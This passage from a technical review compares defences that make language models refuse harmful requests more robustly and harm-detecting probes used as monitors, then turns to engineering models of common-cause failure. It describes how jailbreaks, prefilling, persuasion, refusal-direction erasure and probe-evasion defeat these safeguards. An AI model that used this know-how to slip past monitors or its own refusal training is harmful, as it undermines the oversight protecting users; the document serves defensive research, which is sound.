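where *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the model gives to each next token of the refusal. The model can lower this loss only by finding a way to refuse that doesn't use the erased directions. On harmless prompts the operator is off, and a second term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, as in HARC:

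$$
L = L_{\text{safe}} + \lambda L_{\text{util}}, \qquad \lambda = 1
$$

Without the second term, Gemma2-2B answered only 40.8% of harmless requests.

The 5,000 harmful training prompts come from the Circuit Breakers training set, which HARC also used. The original model generated nearly all the refusals and answers for its own training, because attacks succeeded more often when the training text came from elsewhere. The method needs about twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the benefit comes early. On Gemma2-2B, the mean success rate of four attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round.

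### Results against jailbreaks

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests (100 for one attack on the largest model). They optimised three of the six attacks directly against each defended model: adversarial suffixes, evolved prompts and iterative rewriting. The other three were human-written templates, persuasion and text disguise. A classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not.

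They compared the method with four others. One is refusal training that includes recovery examples, in which the model must stop after a harmful answer has begun. Two are forms of adversarial training, which train the model to resist disturbances to either its input vectors or its internal activations. The fourth is DeepRefusal, the most similar to their own method. The table averages the published results over the five models. The XSTest column covers 50 requests from that set, and ordinary requests are 1,000 everyday instructions.

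| | Attack success | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, ordinary requests | Conversation score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched models | 28.4% | 7.6% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 11.1% | 41.2% | 3.2% | 4.9 |
| Adversarial training on inputs | 4.5% | 53.6% | 5.3% | 5.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 38.8% | 6.0% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.2% | 40.4% | 5.8% | 5.8 |
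| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% | 6.3 |

Fail-closed alignment had the lowest mean attack success, at 1.6% against 2.1% to 11.1% for the other defences. Its lead over latent adversarial training, which disturbs internal activations, was only 0.44 percentage points and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). On Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, latent adversarial training did better. Fail-closed alignment's advantage in false refusals is more convincing. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, against 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defences. But that figure gives equal weight to the two sets of harmless prompts, and on XSTest alone false refusals rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. The training data also included 200 other prompts from XSTest, which probably helped.

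The largest remaining weakness was on Gemma2-9B, where text disguise succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with zero under latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that more capable models are better at recovering the disguised request. But the attack succeeded only 3.0% of the time on their larger Qwen model, so they also consider that Gemma2-9B may be an outlier.

The comparison slightly favours the researchers' own method. For each model, they kept the round that did best on 50 separate harmful requests, using five of the six attacks in the versions made for the original model. They describe no such selection for the other defences, which they took from official releases or trained with recommended settings.

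### What happens when all ten directions are removed

A single strong pathway could keep attack success low, so a low rate doesn't show that a model has several working pathways. To test for redundancy, Coalson and Hong took the trained Llama3-8B and erased the directions one after another until ten were gone. The model then gave harmful answers to only 1% of plain harmful requests.

They compared this with a version trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, so the model could reuse the older ones. Erasing that version's ten directions raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Yet in each version, five of the ten directions made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests when added one at a time. Testing whether directions back each other up therefore means removing them together rather than adding them.

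The redundancy also helps against jailbreaks, but most of the gain came from retraining the model to refuse without its main direction. On Gemma2-2B, 54.8% of attacks succeeded against the original model. The full method, which removes all the earlier directions at once, brought that rate below 2%. This was about a fifth of the rate for the version that removes one direction at a time, so the simpler version's rate must have been under 10%.

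The test with ten directions is limited because the model had been trained to refuse without them. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished Llama3-8B for a new direction and erased only that one, harmful answers rose to 17.0%, more than when all ten old directions were erased together. The training procedure may explain this. Every round erases all the old directions along with the newest, so the model is never trained to fall back on an old direction when a new one fails. In the other three models they tested this way, the figure was at most 1.5%.

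### Whether the pathways fail independently

Coalson and Hong call the pathways independent, but the method enforces only linear independence, which means each new direction must have some component, however small, outside the space spanned by the earlier ones. This is a weaker condition than what safety engineers mean by independence.

Their own measurements suggest that the pathways are not independent in this stronger sense. In Llama3-8B, activations for plain harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five directions, compared with 0.03 or less for harmless requests. Jailbreaks lowered all five similarities. Adversarial suffixes lowered each by 10% to 15%, while evolved prompts and rewriting lowered the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%.

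The attacks lowered all five active directions together, but didn't lower all of them far enough. This is a more accurate description than Coalson and Hong's conclusion that no attack suppresses all the directions simultaneously. Under the strongest suppression, the first two directions fall to about 0.03 or 0.04, close to the level of a harmless request, while the other three stay between about 0.04 and 0.06, and the redundancy depends on that difference. These averages over many prompts don't show how often all five fall far enough on the same prompt, which is when the model would be expected to comply. The remaining five directions showed almost no activity on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds produced mechanisms that a single direction can't describe.

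A protected model's advantage can shrink as an attacker makes more attempts. Against an attack that tries many random variations of each request, the protected Llama2-7B gave a harmful answer to 8.4% of requests within 1,200 attempts and to 14.0% within 7,200. This is still far below the unmodified model's 98.0%.

A prefill attack gives the clearest sign that the pathways can fail from a shared cause. The six prompt attacks succeeded against Llama3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate among the five protected models, but prefilling succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. If any one pathway is enough to produce a refusal, all of them must have failed in those cases. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against the two Gemma models and Qwen, so the weakness depends heavily on the model. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may also need training on prefilled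 answers.

The pathways also all depend on whatever the model uses to recognise harm. Coalson and Hong read examples of rewriting attacks that still succeeded and judged that the protected model had failed to recognise the harm implied in the request. Extra refusal pathways can't help if nothing activates them, and HARC has the same limit. Coalson and Hong did not measure the harm signal separately. Since their search contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, some of their ten directions may represent harm rather than refusal.

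### Other ways to spread refusal through the model

DeepRefusal works with one fixed refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compute it before training and then erase it at random places while they teach the model to refuse. For layer *l* and token *t*, the activation becomes

$$
h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l M_{l,t}\, \hat{\mathbf r}\hat{\mathbf r}^{\top} h_{l,t}
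$$

where **r̂** is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and *Q<sub>l</sub>* and *M<sub>l,t</sub>* are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The model must rebuild its refusal from whichever layers and tokens still carry the direction. Some of the training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which directly addresses prefilling. Across four model families, the method reduced attack success by about 95%.

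DeepRefusal makes the model less dependent on one refusal direction at any particular place, but it doesn't require a second direction to exist. This matters when an attacker looks for a new direction to erase. In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama3-8B, erasing a newly optimised direction produced harmful answers in 37.5% of cases under DeepRefusal and 17.0% under their own method, fail-closed alignment. DeepRefusal can do better against jailbreaks. On the newer Granite-4.1-8B, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against DeepRefusal and 1.9% against fail-closed alignment, but the DeepRefusal model answered only 64.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 99.8% for the fail-closed model.

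Another approach changes the wording of refusals. Chat models tend to refuse in short, nearly identical sentences. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They also included ordinary instructions to preserve usefulness. After they removed the most damaging refusal direction from the weights, these models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% to 20.7% for ordinary versions.

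Removing the direction also damaged the models trained on longer refusals more than the ordinary ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 59.6% to 54.4%, and none of the three stayed fully coherent. This suggests that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities, making it harder to remove without damaging them. However, the refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so an answer that gave only the neutral overview could count as a refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts, and they caution that the method might not resist them.

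Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why uniform refusals are fragile. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations in much the same way, and the result is close to a single direction. Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of a set of vectors. For a matrix *M* with singular values *σ<sub>i</sub>*, which measure how much of *M* lies along each of its main directions, it is

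$$
\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}
$$

The stable rank of the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal equals one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among sixteen first tokens. In the activations of OLMo-2 1B, the small open model that Labunets studied, the stable rank for refusals was only about 1 to 3.

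To test the explanation, Labunets fine-tuned versions of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. Labunets compared the versions at the checkpoints where each first reached a refusal rate of about 60%. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the refusal activations, and erasing one direction then reduced refusals less. Because the experiment changed the openings and kept the questions fixed, it supports the proposed cause better than a comparison of existing models would. However, it covers one small model and an attack that removes only one direction, and Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

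Redundancy can also extend to individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes training that keeps the original refusal neurons inactive and randomly switches off others. Attack success stayed low even when an attacker repeatedly found and removed the new refusal neurons. *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026) likewise locks the existing refusal route during training so that the rest of the network must learn to refuse, and reports that the replacement neurons contribute to refusal once the original route is gone. Both results concern an attacker who can edit the model's weights. An attacker who can only write prompts can't remove chosen neurons, but may suppress old and new ones together.

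### Why the results cannot be ranked against HARC's

Both designs reduce attack success to low rates, but the published numbers don't show which is better because the two teams tested different models in different ways.

| | HARC | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main tests | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Qwen 2.5 (7B, 72B) | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 (2B, 9B), Qwen 2.5 14B |
| Harmful requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 200 from HarmBench and AdvBench |
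| Attacks | Four, none optimised against the defended model | Six, three of them optimised against the defended model |
| Judge | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier |
| Score | Average grade, rescaled from 0 to 1 | Share of answers labelled harmful |

Persuasion attacks had very different results in two studies before any defence was added. Chua and colleagues gave them a score of 0.655 on the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, while Coalson and Hong found that they succeeded 3.2% of the time on the unmodified Llama 3 8B. The models are closely related, so most of the gap probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. A low figure after a defence is added therefore represents a large improvement in the first study but only a small one in the second.

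Comparing percentage reductions wouldn't solve the problem, because the mix of attacks differs too. Code disguise accounts for most of HARC's remaining failures on its two smaller models, and Coalson and Hong did not test it. They tested three ways of encoding or distorting a request's text, but the unmodified models gave harmful answers only 1.3% of the time on average, so a defence had little room to show an effect.

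The two sets of results also share no baseline. Chua and colleagues did not test DeepRefusal or latent adversarial training, and Coalson and Hong did not test Circuit Breakers or preference training. Even a shared baseline might not make the results comparable. After erasing a difference-of-means direction from Llama 3 8B trained with DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues measured 0.2% attack success, while Coalson and Hong measured 16.0%.

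The most important difference for choosing between the designs is how adaptive the attacks used to test them were. Fail-closed alignment was tested with attacks optimised against the defended model's answers, and HARC was not, so the evidence for fail-closed alignment's robustness is stronger. But neither team optimised an attack against the internal structure that its method creates. Such an attack would try to lower the harm and refusal signals together in HARC, or weaken every refusal pathway on the same prompt in fail-closed alignment.

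## Reading the harm signal with a separate detector

HARC and fail-closed alignment both retrain the model to refuse more reliably. A third design leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate detector to read the harm signal and block the exchange when the signal is high. This design can block a harmful exchange even when the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, as long as the detector can read the signal.

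### How Latent Guard decides

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues proposed, reads activations at the last token of the instruction, where they cluster by harmfulness. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, reimplemented it from the original recipe. They took 100 harmful requests that a model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered, and averaged the activations of each group at every layer. A new prompt *x* then gets the score

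$$
\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]
$$

where *h<sub>ℓ</sub>(x)* is the activation at the last instruction token after layer *ℓ*, and *μ<sub>ℓ</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *μ<sub>ℓ</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the harmful and harmless averages. If the score is zero or more, the prompt lies at least as close to the harmful average, and the detector flags it. The system can then cut off the model's response, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. The detector costs almost nothing to run because the model computes these activations anyway.

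Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, on jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded. They found that Latent Guard performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 across classes of jailbreak. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It did especially well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it might also help correct false refusals.

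Zhao and colleagues consider Latent Guard robust to retraining on harmful instructions because the harm signal survived it. This helps only where the detector still runs. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can keep the detector in place, but someone who has downloaded the model's weights can leave it out.

### Comparing detectors at equal false alarms

All the persuasion prompts in that comparison were harmful, so a detector could raise its score by flagging more prompts. Mishra and colleagues removed this advantage by setting the detector's threshold for each model so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded to make the harmful ones look harmless and the harmless ones look harmful. For example, they gave some harmful requests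 a respectable-sounding justification and used violent-sounding words in some harmless ones.

The table gives medians over the 15 models. The ranking score is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Ranking score | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, original recipe | 0.62 | 23% |
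| Latent Guard, 2,000 examples per class | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe at the same token, 2,000 examples per class | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier, 2,000 examples per class | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, 2,000 examples per class | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard's formula at the last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

The original Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than refusal did in 13 models and did not catch more in any model. Llama Guard 3 beat it in every model, which reverses the earlier result. The word-frequency classifier, which doesn't use the model's activations, also ranked the prompts better than Latent Guard did. Every activation detector was nearly perfect on prompts similar to the training data, so the weakness appears only when the wording is unfamiliar.

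The one clear advantage of activations over text was on prompts with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's ranking score was 0.11 higher than that of the sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples. This suggests that a simple average of activations uses only part of the information about harm at that token.

Moving Latent Guard's formula to the last template token raised its catch rate from 23% to 43.9%, but Mishra and colleagues found that there it mostly follows the model's own refusal decision. To show this, they took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let *π<sub>AB</sub>* be the probability that A's detector scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered. Then

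$$
\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1
$$

*Π* would be zero if the two detectors scored every prompt identically, because any success in predicting A's refusals would be an equal failure in predicting B's. A positive value means that each detector tracks its own model's refusals. On ordinary prompts, *Π* was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. On the reworded prompts, it reached 0.42 at the template token, close to the 0.49 obtained from the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

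The same pattern held across all 38 activation detectors in the study. Those with a *Π* of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, while those at 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. Part of the higher catch rate was also an artefact of counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. A check of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. So the detectors that were largely separate from refusal did not clearly outperform it, and the others gained largely by reading the refusal decision more accurately.

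This comparison is somewhat unfair to a detector meant as a backup, because it treats the detector as a replacement for refusal. A backup can be useful even if it catches fewer harmful prompts overall, as long as it catches ones that the model answers. But in a separate test, Latent Guard tended to score harmful prompts lower when the model answered them than when it refused, so it probably catches less than 23% of the harmful prompts that the model answers.

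### Combining the harm and refusal signals

A detector can also read both signals. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2025) measures how far the last token's activation extends along the refusal direction at each layer. It also trains classifiers with curved boundaries to separate harmful from harmless prompts at eight token positions per layer, and keeps the most accurate ones. A random forest, a set of 50 small decision trees that vote, combines these readings into one score.

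The threshold favours avoiding false alarms. Goren and colleagues choose the value that maximises

$$
F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \beta = 0.2
$$

where precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector blocks. With *β* this small, precision counts much more than recall.

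On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlignTree cut the success rate of malware requests from 91% to 4%, iterative rewriting from 51% to 6%, and evolved prompts from 48% to zero. Prompt injection, which tries to override the model's earlier instructions, fell only from 50% to 41%. AlignTree's random forest was trained on other examples of the rewriting and evolved-prompt attacks but not on prompt injection, so it may depend on having seen a class of attack in training. AutoDefense, in which several language models discuss each case, stopped every prompt injection, but it needs about 20 extra model runs and refused up to 8% of ordinary questions.

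AlignTree's detector relies partly on the refusal signal, so it loses some of the separation that motivated Latent Guard. An attack that lowers this signal makes the model more likely to comply and also removes part of the detector's evidence. The classifiers trained on harm may not fully compensate, because five of the eight positions they use are at the end of the prompt, where activations can also reflect the refusal decision.

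### Harm spread over a conversation

Latent Guard reads one prompt, but an attacker can spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look fairly innocent. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran three such attacks, with up to ten turns per conversation, against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They computed harm directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, then tested how well each direction separated attacks from harmless conversations, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

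The separation improved as the attacks went on, mainly in the middle and later layers. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the harm signal. They note that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. That can't fully explain the improvement, because the two kinds of conversation were better separated when the model was given the full history than when it was given only the latest message.

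The result is encouraging for a separate detector, but with limits. The harm signal was weak early in a conversation, so a detector might fire only after several turns. Directions computed from single prompts were less consistent across layers than those computed from the last turn of an attack, and a direction from one kind of attack transferred only moderately to another. A detector would therefore probably need the whole conversation and training examples from several kinds of attack. Husieva and Alvarez did not test a detector, and their evidence is correlational.

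### Probes and classifiers in deployed systems

Developers of commercial models combine probes with separate classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

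In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks got past this design by disguising the answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. They replaced the pair with one classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they added a linear probe that uses activations from every layer of the protected model as it generates text.

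The probe has to judge every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and penalising the probe for calling that passage harmless would teach it the wrong thing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss:

$$
L = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}
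$$

Here *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, *σ* turns it into a probability, *y* is the label, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. *τ* sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. Tokens with the highest harm scores get the most weight, so a low score on a harmless opening adds little to the total penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

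On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the scores of the two classifiers were with each other. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the probe uses information that the classifier misses.

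In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Human testers attacked this system and three earlier ones. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

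| | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in detection is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, while fewer than two would be expected at the rate of the system with two classifiers in sequence. The final system, which includes the probe, also refused slightly more traffic than the two-classifier system, although some of those refusals may have been correct.

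Google DeepMind's system has a similar structure but a narrower task. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to tell from ordinary requests about defending computers. The probe's score *f<sub>p</sub>* decides whether to consult a language model, which returns its own verdict *f*<sub>LM</sub>:

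$$
f(S) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } f_p(S) \le \tau_1 \\
f_{\text{LM}}(S) & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p(S) < \tau_2 \\
1 & \text{if } f_p(S) \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

A result of 1 means the system treats the prompt *S* as an attack. The system trusts the probe when its score is very low or very high, and consults the language model only in between. Consulting the language model about 8% of the time gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. The combination cost about one fiftieth as much as running the language model on every prompt. The error measure gives the most weight to false alarms on unrelated traffic, so the improvement doesn't come from simply flagging more prompts.

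Earlier probes had trouble with long prompts. A probe that averages over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues designed one that takes the highest-scoring token for each of several features. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. But jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult, and the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

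In both companies' systems, the probe selects which exchanges go to the classifier. An attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have recognised it. Anthropic leaves a wide margin by sending the classifier about 110 times as many exchanges as it finally refuses. Running both detectors on all traffic would remove this dependence, but it would also remove most of the saving in computation.

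These deployments support reading activations in general more than reading the harm signal in particular. Both companies train their probes to predict harmful use without restricting them to activity separate from refusal, so the probes may also use the refusal signal.

### The harm signal as evidence in reserve

The case for a separate detector depends on the claim that safety training mainly changes what the model does and leaves its recognition of harm largely unchanged. If so, an attack that defeats refusal may leave the harm signal intact, and a detector can use that signal as evidence even when the model does not.

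*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) supports this with experiments on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. Attacks suppressed one group of heads that refusal depended on, and switching off eight of these raised attack success on Llama-3 from 0% to over 95%. Another group continued to represent harm under attack. A detector that read this second group's activity needed no training and performed competitively with existing detectors.

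Coupling could remove the benefit of a separate harm detector. HARC trains the harm signal directly and brings the harm and refusal directions closer together, so a probe that reads harm afterwards might follow the refusal decision more closely. But the probe might also become more accurate, because the training raises the harm signal on harmful requests. None of the studies above tests a harm probe on the same model before and after coupling, so either outcome is possible. More generally, training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection without changing its behaviour.

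A separate detector also provides no backup when an attack suppresses the harm signal it reads, because the detector then passes the request for the same reason that the model answers it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured activity along a harm direction at the end of the instruction and found that several types of jailbreak lowered it substantially. Chua and colleagues found the same in Llama for rewriting attacks and requests disguised as code. In all 15 models that Mishra and colleagues tested, persuasive justifications lowered Latent Guard's ranking score by 0.10 to 0.37.

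A separate detector can therefore catch cases where the model recognises harm but complies anyway, as happens under many persona attacks. When the model fails to recognise the harm, the system needs another source of evidence, such as a guard model.

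## How nuclear and process engineers count common-cause failures

A second safeguard adds little protection if it tends to fail when the first one does. Engineers who protect reactors and chemical plants have long worked on this problem. In early 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for faults that could disable several safety components at once. The best-known failure of this type occurred at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011.

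### Root cause and coupling factor at Fukushima Daiichi

Three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck, and all three shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Fukushima Daiichi Incident Summary*, all six external power supplies failed and the emergency diesel generators started. About 41 minutes later, a 15-metre tsunami flooded the generators, the batteries and the switchgear, which distributes the power. Three reactor cores melted within three days.

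Almost all of the generators at Fukushima Daiichi failed within minutes, which would have been practically impossible if they had failed independently. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an agency official attributes the meltdowns to the tsunami "bypassing several safety layers".

Engineers distinguish the root cause of such a loss from its coupling factor, as in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The root cause at Fukushima was the tsunami. The coupling factor was the equipment's low position close to the sea, which let one wave reach all of it. A higher sea wall would have addressed the root cause, but would have protected only against floods. Moving some of the generators uphill would have removed the coupling factor and also helped against causes nobody had considered,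 such as a basement fire.

Coupling factors can be hard to see because they often lie in supporting equipment. Most of the plant's diesels relied on seawater for cooling, but three used air. The water did not submerge two of these three, but it flooded their switchgear, so they could not supply power. The third, at Unit 6, had switchgear that stayed dry, and it powered Units 5 and 6, whose fuel did not melt.

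### The beta-factor model

In 1975 the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to include shared causes in a calculation. Take two identical channels, each a chain of equipment that can do the whole job by itself, and let *Q* be the probability that a channel fails when the plant needs it. Fleming divided *Q* into two parts. A share *β*, the beta factor, comes from causes that disable both channels together. The remaining share, 1 − *β*, comes from faults that affect one channel alone:

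$$
Q = (1-\beta)Q + \beta Q
$$

The pair fails if a shared cause strikes, which has probability *βQ*, or if each channel happens to have a fault of its own. The model assumes that the channels' own faults are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

$$
P(\text{both fail}) \approx \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2 + \beta Q
$$

(This is approximate because it counts twice the very rare case in which both things happen.)

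Suppose that each of two channels fails once in a hundred demands, so *Q* = 0.01, and that a tenth of its failures have a shared cause, so *β* = 0.1. The probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.009² = 0.000081 from the channels' own faults plus 0.001 from shared causes, or about 0.00108. If the channels were independent, it would be 0.01² = 0.0001. Shared causes therefore make the pair fail about eleven times as often, although they account for only a tenth of each channel's failures. If one channel has failed, the probability that the other has failed too is about 11%, compared with 1% under independence.

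Adding a third identical channel lowers the probability that every channel fails by only 7%, to 0.009³ + 0.001, or about 0.00100. If the channels were fully independent, the third would lower it by a factor of a hundred. However many channels the designer adds, the probability can't fall below *βQ*. Halving *β* to 0.05 helps much more than adding a third channel, since it lowers the probability for two channels to 0.00059.

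The formula also shows that more reliable channels are more sensitive to shared causes. The term *βQ* outweighs the other term when *β* is larger than roughly *Q*. Shared causes therefore dominate once they account for about 1% of failures in channels that fail once in a hundred demands, or about 0.1% in channels that fail once in a thousand.

### What the alpha-factor model adds

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always disables every channel. This is no restriction when there are two channels, but with three or more it is too pessimistic, because a real cause may disable two pumps and spare the others. The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed in 1987, allows for partial losses. It starts from a record of failure events in groups of *m* components and counts the number *n<sub>k</sub>* in which exactly *k* components failed:

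$$
\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j}
$$

Imagine 100 failure events in groups of three channels. In 90 events one channel failed, in 6 two failed and in 4 all three failed, so the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the plant tests all the channels of a group at the same time, the probability *Q<sub>k</sub>* that a cause disables one particular set of *k* channels and no others is

$$
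Q_k = \frac{k}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}}\cdot\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j j\,\alpha_j}\cdot Q
$$

With *Q* = 0.01 again, this gives 0.0079 for each single channel, 0.00053 for each pair and 0.00105 for all three. A system of two such channels fails with a probability of about 0.0017, and a system of three with about 0.0011. Adding the third channel cuts the risk by roughly a third, because some shared causes that disable the other two leave it working. That reduction is considerably larger than 7%, but still far from a hundredfold improvement.

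The testing schedule changes the answer. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, notes that the standard US guidance, NUREG/CR-5485, distinguishes plants that test the channels together from plants that stagger the tests. For staggered tests, the formula becomes

$$
Q_k = \frac{\alpha_k\,Q}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}}
$$

and the same 100 events imply a probability of only 0.0004 that a shared cause disables all three channels. Testing each channel on a different day gives more separate occasions on which to discover a shared failure. Finding four shared failures on more occasions implies that they are rarer.

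### Where the numbers come from

Estimates of common-cause failure at nuclear plants come mostly from failure reports. *Common Cause Failure Data and Alpha Factor Modeling* (Schroeder, 2015) describes how staff at Idaho National Laboratory search operators' reports to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an industry database for possible common-cause events. An analyst then codes each event as an impact vector, a list of probabilities that it amounted to the failure of one component, two components and so on. This requires judgement, for example when one valve failed and its partner was only corroded. Events in which all the redundant components fail are rare, so a few coding decisions can noticeably change the estimates that matter most.

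The designer of a new system has no such record but can use a checklist instead. Part 6 of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, provides one. The designer earns points for precautions such as separate cables, and the total determines *β*, from 0.5% for well-protected logic units to 10% for poorly protected sensors and valves. According to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, the method covers hardware-related common-cause failures, so it gives no *β* for software errors.

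*Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* is a similar checklist. Its first scoring column gives up to 85 points for putting programmable channels on separate circuit boards, 90 for separate racks and 95 for separate rooms or buildings. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100, while pairing a processor with hardwired electronics earns up to 70. These scores measure general precautions, so they can be misleading about a particular hazard. For example, two racks in the same basement could earn 90 points for separation even though one flood could reach both.

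### Separation, diversity and staggered testing

Separation keeps a local event, such as a fire or a burst pipe, from reaching every channel. The separation needed depends on the hazard, since a wall may protect a channel from a fire but not from an earthquake.

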